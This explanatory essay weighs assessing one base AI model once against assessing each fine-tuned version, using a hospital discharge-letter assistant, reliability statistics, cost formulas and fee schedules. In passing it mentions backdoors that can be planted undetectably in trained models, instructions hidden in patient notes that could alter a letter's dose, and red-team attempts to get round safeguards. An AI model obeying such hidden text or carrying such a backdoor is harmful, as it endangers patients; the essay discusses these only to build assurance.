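# Assuring specialised AI models built on one opaque base model: assess the base once, or every version?

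## Assurance, base models and specialised versions

A base model, also called a foundation model, is a large general-purpose AI model that developers adapt to make other models. A hospital, a law firm and a bank may each run a version of the same base specialised for its own task. Anyone who uses such a version for serious work needs good grounds for believing that it is acceptably safe and reliable, and engineers call the work of providing those grounds assurance. Because the versions share a base, assessors can either examine every version in full or examine the base once, very thoroughly, and then make a smaller check of each version.

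The British engineering company Roke raised this choice in *Understanding Foundation Models*, an article published in March 2023, just after the UK government announced a task force on such models. Roke suggested that assessing a handful of models "to a particularly fine degree" could make the specialised versions much easier to maintain, because nobody would have to repeat the whole assurance process each time. But it added that large and possibly black-box models might make assurance more complicated "if the base assurance model is not clear".

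Roke hopes that sharing the work will save money. It will if one deep assessment plus many small checks costs less than many full assessments, and anyone who knows the prices can calculate the break-even number of versions. The doubt is whether a finding about the base gives anyone a reason to believe something about a version. A shared assessment could save money but prove nothing about the versions, and making it sound could require such long checks of each version that the saving disappears. Roke gave no figures for the saving and did not explain how a finding would pass from a base to its versions.

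Roke took the term "foundation model" from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the Stanford report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) that named this class of models. By then, almost all leading language-processing models were adapted from a few bases, such as Google's BERT. Bommasani and colleagues argued that one improvement to a base could benefit every model built on it, but that the base was also a single point of failure because adapted models would inherit its defects. Whether an assessor finds or misses a defect in the base therefore affects every downstream user. However, the report asserted inheritance more firmly than it measured it, and how reliably defects and good behaviour pass from a base to its adapted versions is an empirical question.

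### Making and adapting a base model

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights and build a usable system. They first collect and filter a very large body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, they run the data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller datasets and feedback that rewards good answers. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, a web search or a filter for harmful content, to make a system people can use. Building a leading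 system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Engineers often use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pre-trained. However, a hospital or software company usually starts from a model that has also been post-trained, so that model is its base. It can then specialise the base in several ways, some of which change the weights.

Full fine-tuning continues the training on a dataset smaller than the original one, such as a large set of radiological images, and can change any weight in the network. It produces a new set of weights as large as the old one.

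Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small add-on instead. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. To a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). Training adjusts only B and A. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the add-on 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. The stored copy of W stays intact, so a user can recover the original model by detaching the add-on. While the add-on is in place, however, the model computes with W + BA, and any of those numbers may differ from the base's, so LoRA counts as fine-tuning for assurance purposes.

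LoRA also reduces the computing resources needed to produce each version. A variant called QLoRA saves memory by holding the base weights in compressed form during training. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, a radiation oncology team used QLoRA to train a model to write physician letters on a single hospital workstation, after finding the base models inadequate without adaptation.

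Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The system searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input along with the user's question. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes such an assistant at a European university hospital. The assistant draws on patient data, internal documents and medical literature. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it over five months.

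Written instructions, or prompts, do not change the weights either. A developer can use them to tell the model what to produce and in what form, and perhaps to show it a few examples. The London project in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* developed template prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4 on 43 hospital stays and tested them on nine.

Adding retrieval or prompts does not change the base model, so earlier test results still describe it, though they may be little evidence of how it behaves on the new inputs. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the earlier results may no longer describe it accurately.

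Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, compared several of these methods at a Swiss hospital. They fine-tuned one open model, Mixtral 8×7B, into three versions, for planned chemotherapy, acute coronary syndrome and acute lower back pain, each trained on between 1,028 and 1,920 cases. Nine physicians rated the resulting letters on a scale from 9 to 45. The median was 28 with instructions only, 32 with instructions and four example letters, and 33 after fine-tuning. The physicians agreed poorly with one another, so the one-point gap between the last two is weak evidence of a clinical difference. A hospital concerned about assurance might reasonably use example letters and leave the model's weights unchanged, although measures of textual overlap with doctors' own letters favoured fine-tuning more clearly.

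### An assurance case for a discharge-letter assistant

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assurance as the process of justifying claims that a system will never, or only very rarely, behave in certain harmful ways. The justification is usually set out in an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. It has a top claim, sub-claims that together support it, evidence such as tests or measurements, and an argument that connects them.

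A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on several thousand of its past discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during the stay and what should happen next. The assistant would then draft each letter from the patient's record, for a hospital doctor to correct and sign. The top claim might read: *on this hospital's general medical wards, with a doctor checking every draft, letters made with the assistant are no more likely to harm patients than letters doctors write unaided.* This claim specifies a context of use (the task, the users and the surroundings), which a base model lacks. Bommasani and colleagues observed that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about that of a model that people may adapt to any number of unforeseen purposes.

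| Sub-claim | Evidence | Could it come from the base? |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model copes with clinical language and has no built-in defect that would corrupt letters | Tests of language and medical vocabulary; attempts to make the model obey instructions hidden in a patient's notes; records of the training data; searches for tampering | Yes, provided the results still hold after fine-tuning |
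| Harmful omissions and inventions in the drafts stay below an agreed rate | Doctors' comparison of drafts with the full records of a random sample of this hospital's patients | No; tests of the base on other summaries can only suggest where to look |
| Doctors catch most of the errors that remain | A trial with planted errors on ordinary busy shifts; logs of edits and incidents | No |

To take invented numbers, if 2 per cent of drafts contained a harmful error and doctors missed one such error in ten, then 0.2 per cent of signed letters would contain one, and the hospital could compare that figure with its rate for unaided letters. The sub-claim about the underlying model covers faults that this calculation leaves out because they are too rare to turn up in a sample or stay hidden until a particular input triggers them. Roke pointed out that methods already exist for planting undetectable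 backdoors in trained models, so a search for tampering that finds nothing is only partial evidence.

Measuring the error rate in drafts requires a definition of error. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* offers usable definitions for discharge instructions. An omission is the absence of important clinical information that is in the reference text and needed for safe care. A hallucination is clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor implies. For the assistant, the full patient record would be a better reference than the doctor's old letter, because old letters contain errors too.

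Trials in hospitals show why the error rate has to be measured where the model is used. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* reports a study in which 12 doctors judged summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They approved 92 per cent of the machine's drafts with only minor changes, against 70 per cent of the clinicians' summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports the opposite result at a Dutch academic hospital, where both reviewers trusted 85.3 per cent of the machine's summaries and 95.5 per cent of the physicians' across 292 pairs. The hospitals and the questions put to reviewers differed, so the results do not contradict each other, but neither can be used to predict the rate at a third hospital.

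Examining a language model, whether the base or a specialised version, cannot establish how carefully tired doctors will check the letters it drafts. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has used an AI tool for discharge letters since August 2025. According to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), the Royal College of GPs wants an independent evaluation, including tests in high-pressure environments, before wider use. The head of the group Understanding Data warned that mistakes could go unnoticed if clinicians stop checking drafts carefully.

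English health regulation already divides the work in a similar way. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that one standard sets duties for manufacturers of health IT systems and the other for organisations that deploy them. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer must hand over its safety case report, and the hospital must still assess its own setting and local risks. Part of a safety case can therefore pass from one party to another, and modular safety cases take this practice further. But a company that trains a general base model may be neither manufacturer nor deployer, and NHS England accepts that the current standards do not adequately address AI.

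### What "black box" can mean

Most of the evidence in the example consists of tests, which establish less than people tend to expect. Suppose a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of a further m hours without failure is n/(n + m). That chance is one half for another n hours and one in eleven for another 10n hours. Bloomfield and Rushby use the one-half result to show that aircraft makers cannot rely on testing alone, because supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of testing.

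A letter assistant can meet a less strict standard. Even so, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen drafts and find no harmful errors to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains one. Burn and colleagues had the resources for physicians to rate letters for only 30 patient records.

Understanding how a system works reduces this burden. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers have examined the design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. If assessors could gain such confidence in a base model, and if that confidence still held after fine-tuning, every version would need fewer tests of its own. An opaque base puts both the saving and the justification at risk, because confidence in each version has to come almost entirely from that version's own test results. People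 call a base model a black box for at least three reasons, and the evidence assessors lack is different in each case.

Some developers keep a model's weights to themselves and let customers use the model only over the internet. Outsiders can send inputs and study outputs, but they cannot examine the network or confirm that the model they tested is still the one running. *Assuring AI foundation models*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, covers a discussion in which one speaker said the scope to interrogate such models was "significantly limited", which raised the need for trust. Giving an assessor privileged access could remove this obstacle.

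**Undisclosed training.** A developer may publish a model's weights without disclosing its training data or how it was trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds disclosure of training data and development methods limited and inconsistent, though some developers are highly transparent and others have trade secrets to protect. Without this information, an assessor cannot tell whether a model scored well on a test because it is capable or because its training data included the questions, and cannot trace the source of a suspicious behaviour. The weights do not supply this information, so the assessor needs the developer to disclose it.

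Researchers cannot yet fully explain why a large model produces a given output, even when they have all its weights and training documents. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to how developers build such models, by experimenting on examples instead of working from a design that someone could check line by line. Access and disclosure do not remove this obstacle, which is what prevents assessors from achieving the tenfold gain from understanding.

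If the hospital builds its discharge-letter assistant on a typical open model, it avoids only the problem of withheld weights. Bloomfield and Rushby compare such components to the bought-in "software of uncertain pedigree" that engineers have long had to fit into critical systems. They prefer to place little trust in the component and surround it with simpler checks. For example, a short conventional program could compare every drug and dose in a draft letter with the prescribing record and stop any letter that did not match. This check would work without any evidence about the base model, but it would not detect a diagnosis missing from the free text.

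## What it costs to assess once or every time

Simple checks around an untrusted model cost money too, because engineers have to design and test them for each new use. Whether a thorough study of the base is better value depends on how many versions people make from it and how much other work the study replaces.

### The break-even number of versions

Let N be the number of specialised versions and F the cost of a full assessment of one version. Let B be the cost of one thorough assessment of the base, and d the cost of the smaller check that each version still needs. Repeated assessment costs N × F, and shared assessment costs B + N × d. Sharing is cheaper when

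N > B / (F − d)

Suppose, with invented prices, that B is $1 million, F is $100,000 and d is $40,000. Sharing saves $60,000 on each version, so it takes 17 versions to recover the million. With five versions, sharing costs $1.2 million and repeated assessment costs $500,000; with 50, sharing costs $3 million and repeated assessment costs $5 million. If the smaller check cost $80,000, the assessor would need 51 versions to come out ahead by sharing.

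The result also depends on how thorough a "full" assessment of a version is. At these prices, it is far less thorough than the study of the base. If a regulator wanted every version examined as thoroughly as the base, F would be at least $1 million, and sharing would save money from the second version onward.

So far every finding about the base holds for every version. Suppose instead that carry-over fails with probability q, that the smaller check reveals the failure, and that the version then needs a full assessment as well. The average cost of a version under sharing rises from d to d + qF, and sharing is cheaper when

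N > B / (F(1 − q) − d)

The assessor needs 34 versions at q = 0.3, twice as many as before, and 101 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.6 the denominator reaches zero, because the average version then costs as much to assess as a full assessment would have, and no number of versions recovers the million. In general, sharing cannot save money once q reaches 1 − d/F.

That limit is so strict because the formula counts the money spent on a failed check as wasted. An assessor who could reuse the check's results would pay only F − d to complete the full assessment, so the condition would become N > B / ((1 − q)(F − d)). This gives 24 versions at q = 0.3 and 42 at q = 0.6. It is therefore worth designing the smaller check as the first part of a full assessment.

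The formula leaves out the cases in which the smaller check misses a failure and the assessor saves money by approving a version on false grounds. Running fewer tests lowers d but makes these cases more likely, so a low d is an advantage only if the check still finds the failures it should.

The formula also gives only an average. With 34 versions and q = 0.3, an assessor would expect about ten extra full assessments, costing about $1 million. If each failure comes from a problem specific to one version's fine-tuning, the actual number will probably be close to ten. But if the original finding about the base was wrong, all 34 versions may need reassessment at once, which would cost $3.4 million.

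Developers may replace a base after a few months. If they do so every six months for two years, the assessor pays B four times. The break-even number, counted across all versions made in those two years, then rises from 17 to 67, or to 134 at q = 0.3. If each successor cost half as much to assess, because the staff and methods were already in place, the break-even number would be 42 when every finding carried over.

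| Situation, at the invented prices | Versions needed before sharing is cheaper |
|---|---|
| Every finding carries over | 17 |
| Carry-over fails for 30 per cent of versions | 34 |
| Carry-over fails for 50 per cent | 101 |
| Carry-over fails for 60 per cent or more | No number is enough |
| Four bases in two years, every finding carries over | 67 in total |
| Four bases in two years, carry-over fails for 30 per cent | 134 in total |

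An organisation that moves all its existing versions to each new base, however, would have to assess every version again under either approach, so its break-even number stays at 17 versions per base. A hospital that has downloaded a model's weights can instead keep the old base and avoid the expense of reassessment, but it would miss any improvements in the new one.

Few hospitals will have 17 versions, so the owners would usually have to pool their money. Seventeen owners would each pay about $58,800 towards the base and $40,000 for their own checks, and each would save less than $1,200. An owner who let the others pay for the base and then read their findings would save $60,000, so the developer of the base or a public body is more likely to pay for it than a group of users.

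### How many tests of a version a base result can replace

The hospital in the discharge-letter example needed 3,000 error-free drafts because of a general rule. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, an assessor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n.

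The tests have to resemble real use and be independent of one another. If a tester writes 30,000 prompts by filling in names and dates in 300 templates, the results may provide little more evidence than 300 tests would.

Suppose a base model passes n = 30,000 good tests. Its failure rate is then below about 3/n, or 1 in 10,000. If a version made from it may fail more often than the base by at most δ (delta), the bound for the version is 3/n + δ. With δ = 0.01, that is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, or roughly 1 in 99. Passing ten times as many tests on the base would lower the bound only to 0.01001, and perfect knowledge of the base would still leave it at 0.01. Passing about 300 tests on the version itself would give the same assurance about the version as the 30,000 tests on the base.

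The assessor also needs a reason to believe the value of δ. Someone who tests the version 300 times to show that δ is no more than 0.01 already has the bound and gains nothing from having assessed the base. The assessor could instead get δ from experience with earlier versions, as long as the new one was made in a similar way. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident in both the base's bound and δ, confidence in the combined bound may be as low as 90 per cent.

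The failure rate can rise even when nobody changes the weights. Suppose a model makes a harmful error in 0.1 per cent of routine letters and in 2 per cent of letters for patients who take many drugs. Its overall rate is 0.29 per cent on a ward where one patient in ten takes many drugs, and 1.05 per cent on a ward where half do, so δ is 0.0076.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, point out that if the tests contain more of the difficult inputs than real use will, the failure rate in testing should be at least as high as the rate in use. An assessor could therefore test a base on a deliberately hard mix of inputs, which would make the result useful to more of the base's users. This would not protect against changes to the weights, which can alter the failure rate on every type of input.

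IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is much stricter. According to Salako and colleagues, it accepts a record of past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. A fine-tuned model would fail that condition. Salako and colleagues consider the rule too harsh, because small changes can reduce reliability drastically but rarely do. They suggest basing the level of doubt on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse.

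Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how such doubt affects a safety claim. They considered an old system and a replacement meant to improve on it, such as two generations of equipment for shutting down a nuclear reactor. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse than the old. Many sets of beliefs about the two failure rates fit those statements, and Littlewood and colleagues looked for the set that gives the new system the highest expected failure rate.

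Before anyone tests the new system, that worst-case rate is 0.11. Nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent doubt about the change. If the assessor were certain that the old system met the 1-in-1,000 level, the rate would fall only to 0.10. Ten tests of the new system without a failure reduce the worst-case rate to 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104. More tests cannot bring it below 0.001, because the assessor has claimed nothing better for the old system.

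Ten tests provide very little assurance on their own. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would still expect a failure rate of about 0.08 after the system passes all ten. Evidence about an old system can therefore replace a lot of testing, provided someone also tests the new one a little.

This result is much more encouraging than the calculation with δ because the two allow for different kinds of damage. In the example from Littlewood and colleagues, the change probably did no harm but may have done serious harm, and ten tests are enough to make a disastrous failure rate unlikely. In the calculation with δ, every version may be slightly worse than the base, and a few tests cannot detect one extra failure per hundred inputs. A small check is therefore useful if fine-tuning occasionally ruins a model, but of little use if fine-tuning usually makes the model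 a little worse. Experiments on safety drift can help show which is more common.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor can be too optimistic if they take the range of likely failure rates for the old system as the starting point for the new one and then update it with new test results. This can happen even when the new system is certainly no worse, because the developers may have removed only the gross faults, which tests would have exposed anyway, and left moderate faults that often survive testing.

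Their two systems do the same job in the same surroundings, unlike a general model and a discharge-letter assistant. To use the method, a hospital would first need results from testing the base model on the kind of letters the hospital writes, and even a thorough general assessment may not include any.

### What it costs to run the tests

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser. They used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, which is less than $2 a run and about $4,400 a model.

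Costs vary widely around that average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), an analysis by the EvalEval Coalition, puts the cost of one run through GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, at between $7.80 and $2,829. The price depends on the model, the software that runs it as an agent and how much text the model may produce. A higher price does not guarantee a better result. On a set of web tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and reached 40 per cent accuracy, while another cost $171 and reached 42 per cent.

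An agent's test results therefore describe a particular combination of model and software. If two companies build agents on the same unaltered base but use different software, neither can rely on the other's score for its own agent. This limits what an assessor can learn about future agents by testing the base in a single set-up.

The leaderboard's prices cover a single attempt at each task, but an agent's results can vary between attempts. On a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, performance can drop from 60 per cent on one run to 25 per cent when the measure requires consistency over eight runs. A hospital or bank that cares about reliability therefore needs repeated runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, or about $36,000 a model.

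Shortening the tests saves far more computing on static benchmarks, which ask a model separate questions and mark the answers, than on agent benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing needed for one large collection of static benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, because a small share of the questions accounted for most of the differences. For agents, the best method runs only tasks with a past pass rate of 30 to 70 per cent, and it cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each agent task is a long run with its own random variation, so there are fewer redundant tasks to drop.

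Evaluators could also share results instead of paying for the same run twice. The EvalEval analysis reports that developers, academics, auditors and journalists test overlapping sets of models but publish only a single score, without the detailed records. It argues that reusing each expensive result just once would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. This sharing is safe for assurance because everyone applies the results to the model that was tested. It lowers B for each participant but doesn't show whether a finding holds for a fine-tuned version.

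The invented figure of $1 million for B is not unreasonably high. Cottier (2025) suggested in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that evaluating new AI capabilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year. That rough estimate covered the newest capabilities across the whole field, not the assessment of one base model.

Testing prices are also changing quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the price of running the benchmarks on the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and produced much more text before answering. An assessor who accepts a fixed level of ability will therefore pay less for testing each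 year, but one who studies every new leading base will probably pay more each time. A higher B raises the number of versions needed to recover it.

### Choosing fewer safety questions

Two studies from 2026 try to shorten safety benchmarks with item response theory, a method that designers of school and university examinations use. Instead of counting correct answers, it estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. For a model with ability θ and a question with difficulty b and sharpness a, the chance of a safe answer is

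P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When the model's ability θ equals the question's difficulty b, the chance P of a safe answer is one half. A question is most informative when the result is hardest to predict, and its information value is a²P(1 − P). If a is 2, a question matched to the model's ability has a value of 1. A question two units easier, which the model would answer safely 98 per cent of the time, has a value of about 0.07. An adaptive test updates the estimate of θ after each answer and selects the most informative remaining question.

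Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the method to answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in all. For models left out of the fitting, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score on each of three benchmarks, 97 to 99 per cent fewer than in the full benchmark. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard measures whether it answers harmless requests that look dangerous.

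A small organisation could get much of that saving by picking 50 questions at random, with no statistical model. With 50 questions, random choice did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks. With only ten, adaptive selection gave errors 18 to 34 per cent smaller than random choice.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that savings varied more widely. They measured how many questions it took to rank ten unseen models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of at least 0.9 (1 means an identical order). The table gives their results for adaptive selection.

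| Benchmark | Questions in full | Adaptive questions needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 99.9% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 95% |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 94% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 96%, but random choice did as well |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached after 3,000 | None by this measure; random choice needed about 556 |

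Before anyone can use an adaptive test, somebody has to run the full benchmarks on many models to estimate the difficulty of the questions. Spagliardi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for benchmarks that people will use on many models, not for a single evaluation. If this calibration takes full runs on 100 models and each short test then saves almost a whole run, the savings exceed the initial work only after slightly more than 100 further models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released their data, so a later assessor who needs the same benchmarks can avoid most of this work.

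A short test may also be enough to detect that fine-tuning has changed a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated that 40 questions per benchmark would distinguish 99.5 per cent of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models. Of the 41 pairs the test could not separate, 24 were different releases or sizes from the same developer. A version and its base are also closely related, so the test may be less likely to distinguish them than the average pair.

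Neither study reduces the testing needed to show that a failure is rare. If a model answers ten questions safely, its failure rate could, on that evidence alone, still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The adaptive estimate is much tighter because it also uses results from the other models, on the assumption that the new one follows the same pattern. A specialised version with one unusual defect may not. Even if a model answered all 400 HarmBench questions without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 130. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing a benchmark score with fewer questions does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

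### People, trials and fees

Cheap benchmarks don't reduce the cost of human judgement. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to compare a draft letter with the patient's full record. Checking the 3,000 drafts in the discharge-letter example would take 500 hours and cost $75,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. That is about 17 times the average cost of evaluating a model on the agent leaderboard. Having two doctors read every letter independently would double the cost. Each hospital would need its own review, because the review measures errors on that hospital's patients.

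Prices for clinical trials of AI are harder to find. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a British charity, says in AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point* that formal trials take years and serious funding. Faster evaluations by individual hospitals vary greatly in quality, and few hospitals publish them. Other hospitals cannot reuse the relevant parts of an unpublished evaluation.

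Regulators, by contrast, publish their charges. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software, lists its fees for the year from October 2026 in *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. A 510(k) application, for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, costs $28,653, or $7,163 for a small business. A De Novo request, for a new type of device with low or moderate risk, costs $191,020. Premarket approval, which the highest-risk devices generally need, costs $636,732. In most cases, manufacturers also pay $13,785 a year for each manufacturing site. According to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, 51 per cent of the companies that filed 510(k)s in the 2025 financial year qualified as small businesses.

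A company that filed separate 510(k)s for ten versions of one model would pay $286,530 at the full rate. The fee schedule has no discount for a shared base. A "special" 510(k), which a manufacturer can use for some changes to its own device, costs the same as any other. Premarket approval is closer to shared assessment, since a 180-day supplement for a significant change to an approved device costs $95,510, or 15 per cent of the original fee. But the FDA must already have approved the device for a medical purpose, and a general-purpose base has no such approval.

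European prices are less settled. BSI, the British standards and certification company, wants to become a notified body, an organisation with official authority to assess certain high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), published before it had that authority, lists the prices it intends to charge. The application costs €6,535 for a company with up to ten sites. BSI charges €4,356 a day, for a minimum of three days, to review an AI system's documentation and, where necessary, its data and models. Together, these cost at least €19,603 before any discount. Micro, small and medium-sized companies get between 10 and 20 per cent off all fees.

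BSI also charges €2,390 a day to examine the company's quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products). After certification, it charges at least €2,720 a year and at least €1,088 each time the certificate changes. Existing clients of its regulatory services pay half the application fee, and a company that already holds certain management certificates may need a shorter examination of its procedures. These reductions are based on the company's own earlier assessments. BSI does not list an earlier assessment of the base model among the factors that affect how long it spends on the technical review.

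Few companies have had to pay such fees yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The assessor's fee may also be much smaller than the cost of preparing for the assessment. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a dispute over the EU's official cost estimate. The analyst Ben Mueller included the hundreds of thousands of euros needed to set up a quality management system. European Commission staff left this cost out because, they said, most companies that make AI systems already had a quality management system. A company that sells ten specialised models needs to set up only one quality management system, whether or not the models share a base, while ten separate companies would each need their own.

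These prices change the break-even calculation. Suppose a full assessment costs $140,000, made up of $35,000 for repeated agent tests, $75,000 for doctors' time and a $30,000 regulatory fee. A study of the base can replace only the agent tests. If a tenth of those tests is enough to confirm that the base results still hold, assessing each version costs $108,500, which is $31,500 less than a full assessment. It then takes 32 versions to recover the cost of a $1 million base assessment, even if the base results hold for every version.

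Suppose somebody shortens the agent tests by a factor of 3.5, the best result so far for such benchmarks. The tests for a full assessment then cost $10,000 and the re-check costs $1,000, so sharing saves only $9,000 on each version and the break-even number rises to 112 versions. Cheaper tests weaken the financial case for sharing unless they also make the base much cheaper to assess. If most of the $1 million pays for specialists who examine training records and search for hidden faults, shorter benchmarks will hardly reduce it.

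Many users do not pay for a full assessment. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals. Of those that used AI or other predictive models, 61 per cent had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent had checked for bias. For a hospital that checks nothing, a shared assessment would be an extra expense, so it would have to be justified by better evidence rather than savings.

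## Splitting an assurance case between the base and its versions

A shared assessment produces better evidence only if each version's assurance case contains a part about the base that other versions can reuse. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that such a part is hard to write because people who assess base models ask different questions from those who assess finished systems, and answering one set of questions does not automatically help with the other.

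### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use the term "upstream safety" for work on a model's capabilities, apart from any particular application. Google DeepMind, for example, checks whether its models could help someone develop a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Assessors run benchmarks and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave.

Downstream safety is the older engineering practice of assessing a system in the place where people will use it. Engineers start from a hazard (a situation that could cause harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate) and work back to the faults that could produce it. The hazards depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home might press too hard on a frail resident, so its makers would limit its force. A factory robot mainly endangers the staff who maintain it, so the best protection may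 be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

The two groups also work with very different failure rates. In some upstream tests, attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed in tens of per cent of cases, while downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million hours. McDermid and colleagues point out that nobody can judge whether the upstream figure is acceptable without knowing the context of use. A hospital might not mind much if a determined doctor could make the letter assistant write something offensive, but it would mind if the same weakness let a stray sentence in a patient's notes change the dose in the letter.

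### A safety case in four modules

McDermid and colleagues join the two practices in a modular safety case. A module is a part of the argument with its own claims and evidence, which people writing other parts can rely on without repeating the work. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same four modules in more detail (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). The table applies them to the discharge-letter assistant, from the top of the case down.

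| Module | What its authors argue | What they must give the authors of the module above |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients and staff share the benefits and remaining risks fairly | Nothing; this is the top of the case |
| System | The hospital has identified the hazards and controls them well enough | The remaining risk, who bears it, and how the assistant changes doctors' work |
| Purpose-specific model | The specialised model meets the limits that the system's designers set | Error rates on this hospital's letters, and the conditions in which they hold |
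| General-purpose model | The base has certain abilities and lacks certain dangerous behaviours | Test results, known ways of failing, and the limits of both |

The system's designers, in turn, give the model's developers requirements to meet. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden large change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can harm the patient. The original model recommended such a change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. After the developers altered the training to penalise sudden changes, the model's figure fell to 8 per cent. Setting this requirement took knowledge of the drug and the patients, so a general assessment of a base model would probably not have included it.

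The least developed part of the scheme is the connection between the two model modules, through which anything reused from a shared assessment must pass. Habli and colleagues draw it as an optional link, since many specialised models build on general ones, but they do not specify which evidence it should carry.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream assessors could pass on "deviation classes", which are general ways a model's behaviour departs from what people intended. One example is distributional shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training. Downstream engineers would then work out how such a shift could affect their own system. If a self-driving car moved from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether the shared signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, which affects how far away the car can detect them.

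A hospital could do something similar with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which engineers examine a system using a list of prompt words. "Omission" might make them think of an allergy missing from the letter, "commission" of an invented diagnosis, and "other than" of the wrong drug. If upstream assessors had reported that the base confuses drugs with similar names, the hospital would test for that first. McDermid and colleagues describe deviation classes for general-purpose models as speculative so far. Even with a good list, the hospital would know where to look but not how often each failure occurs.

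### A contract for the base model

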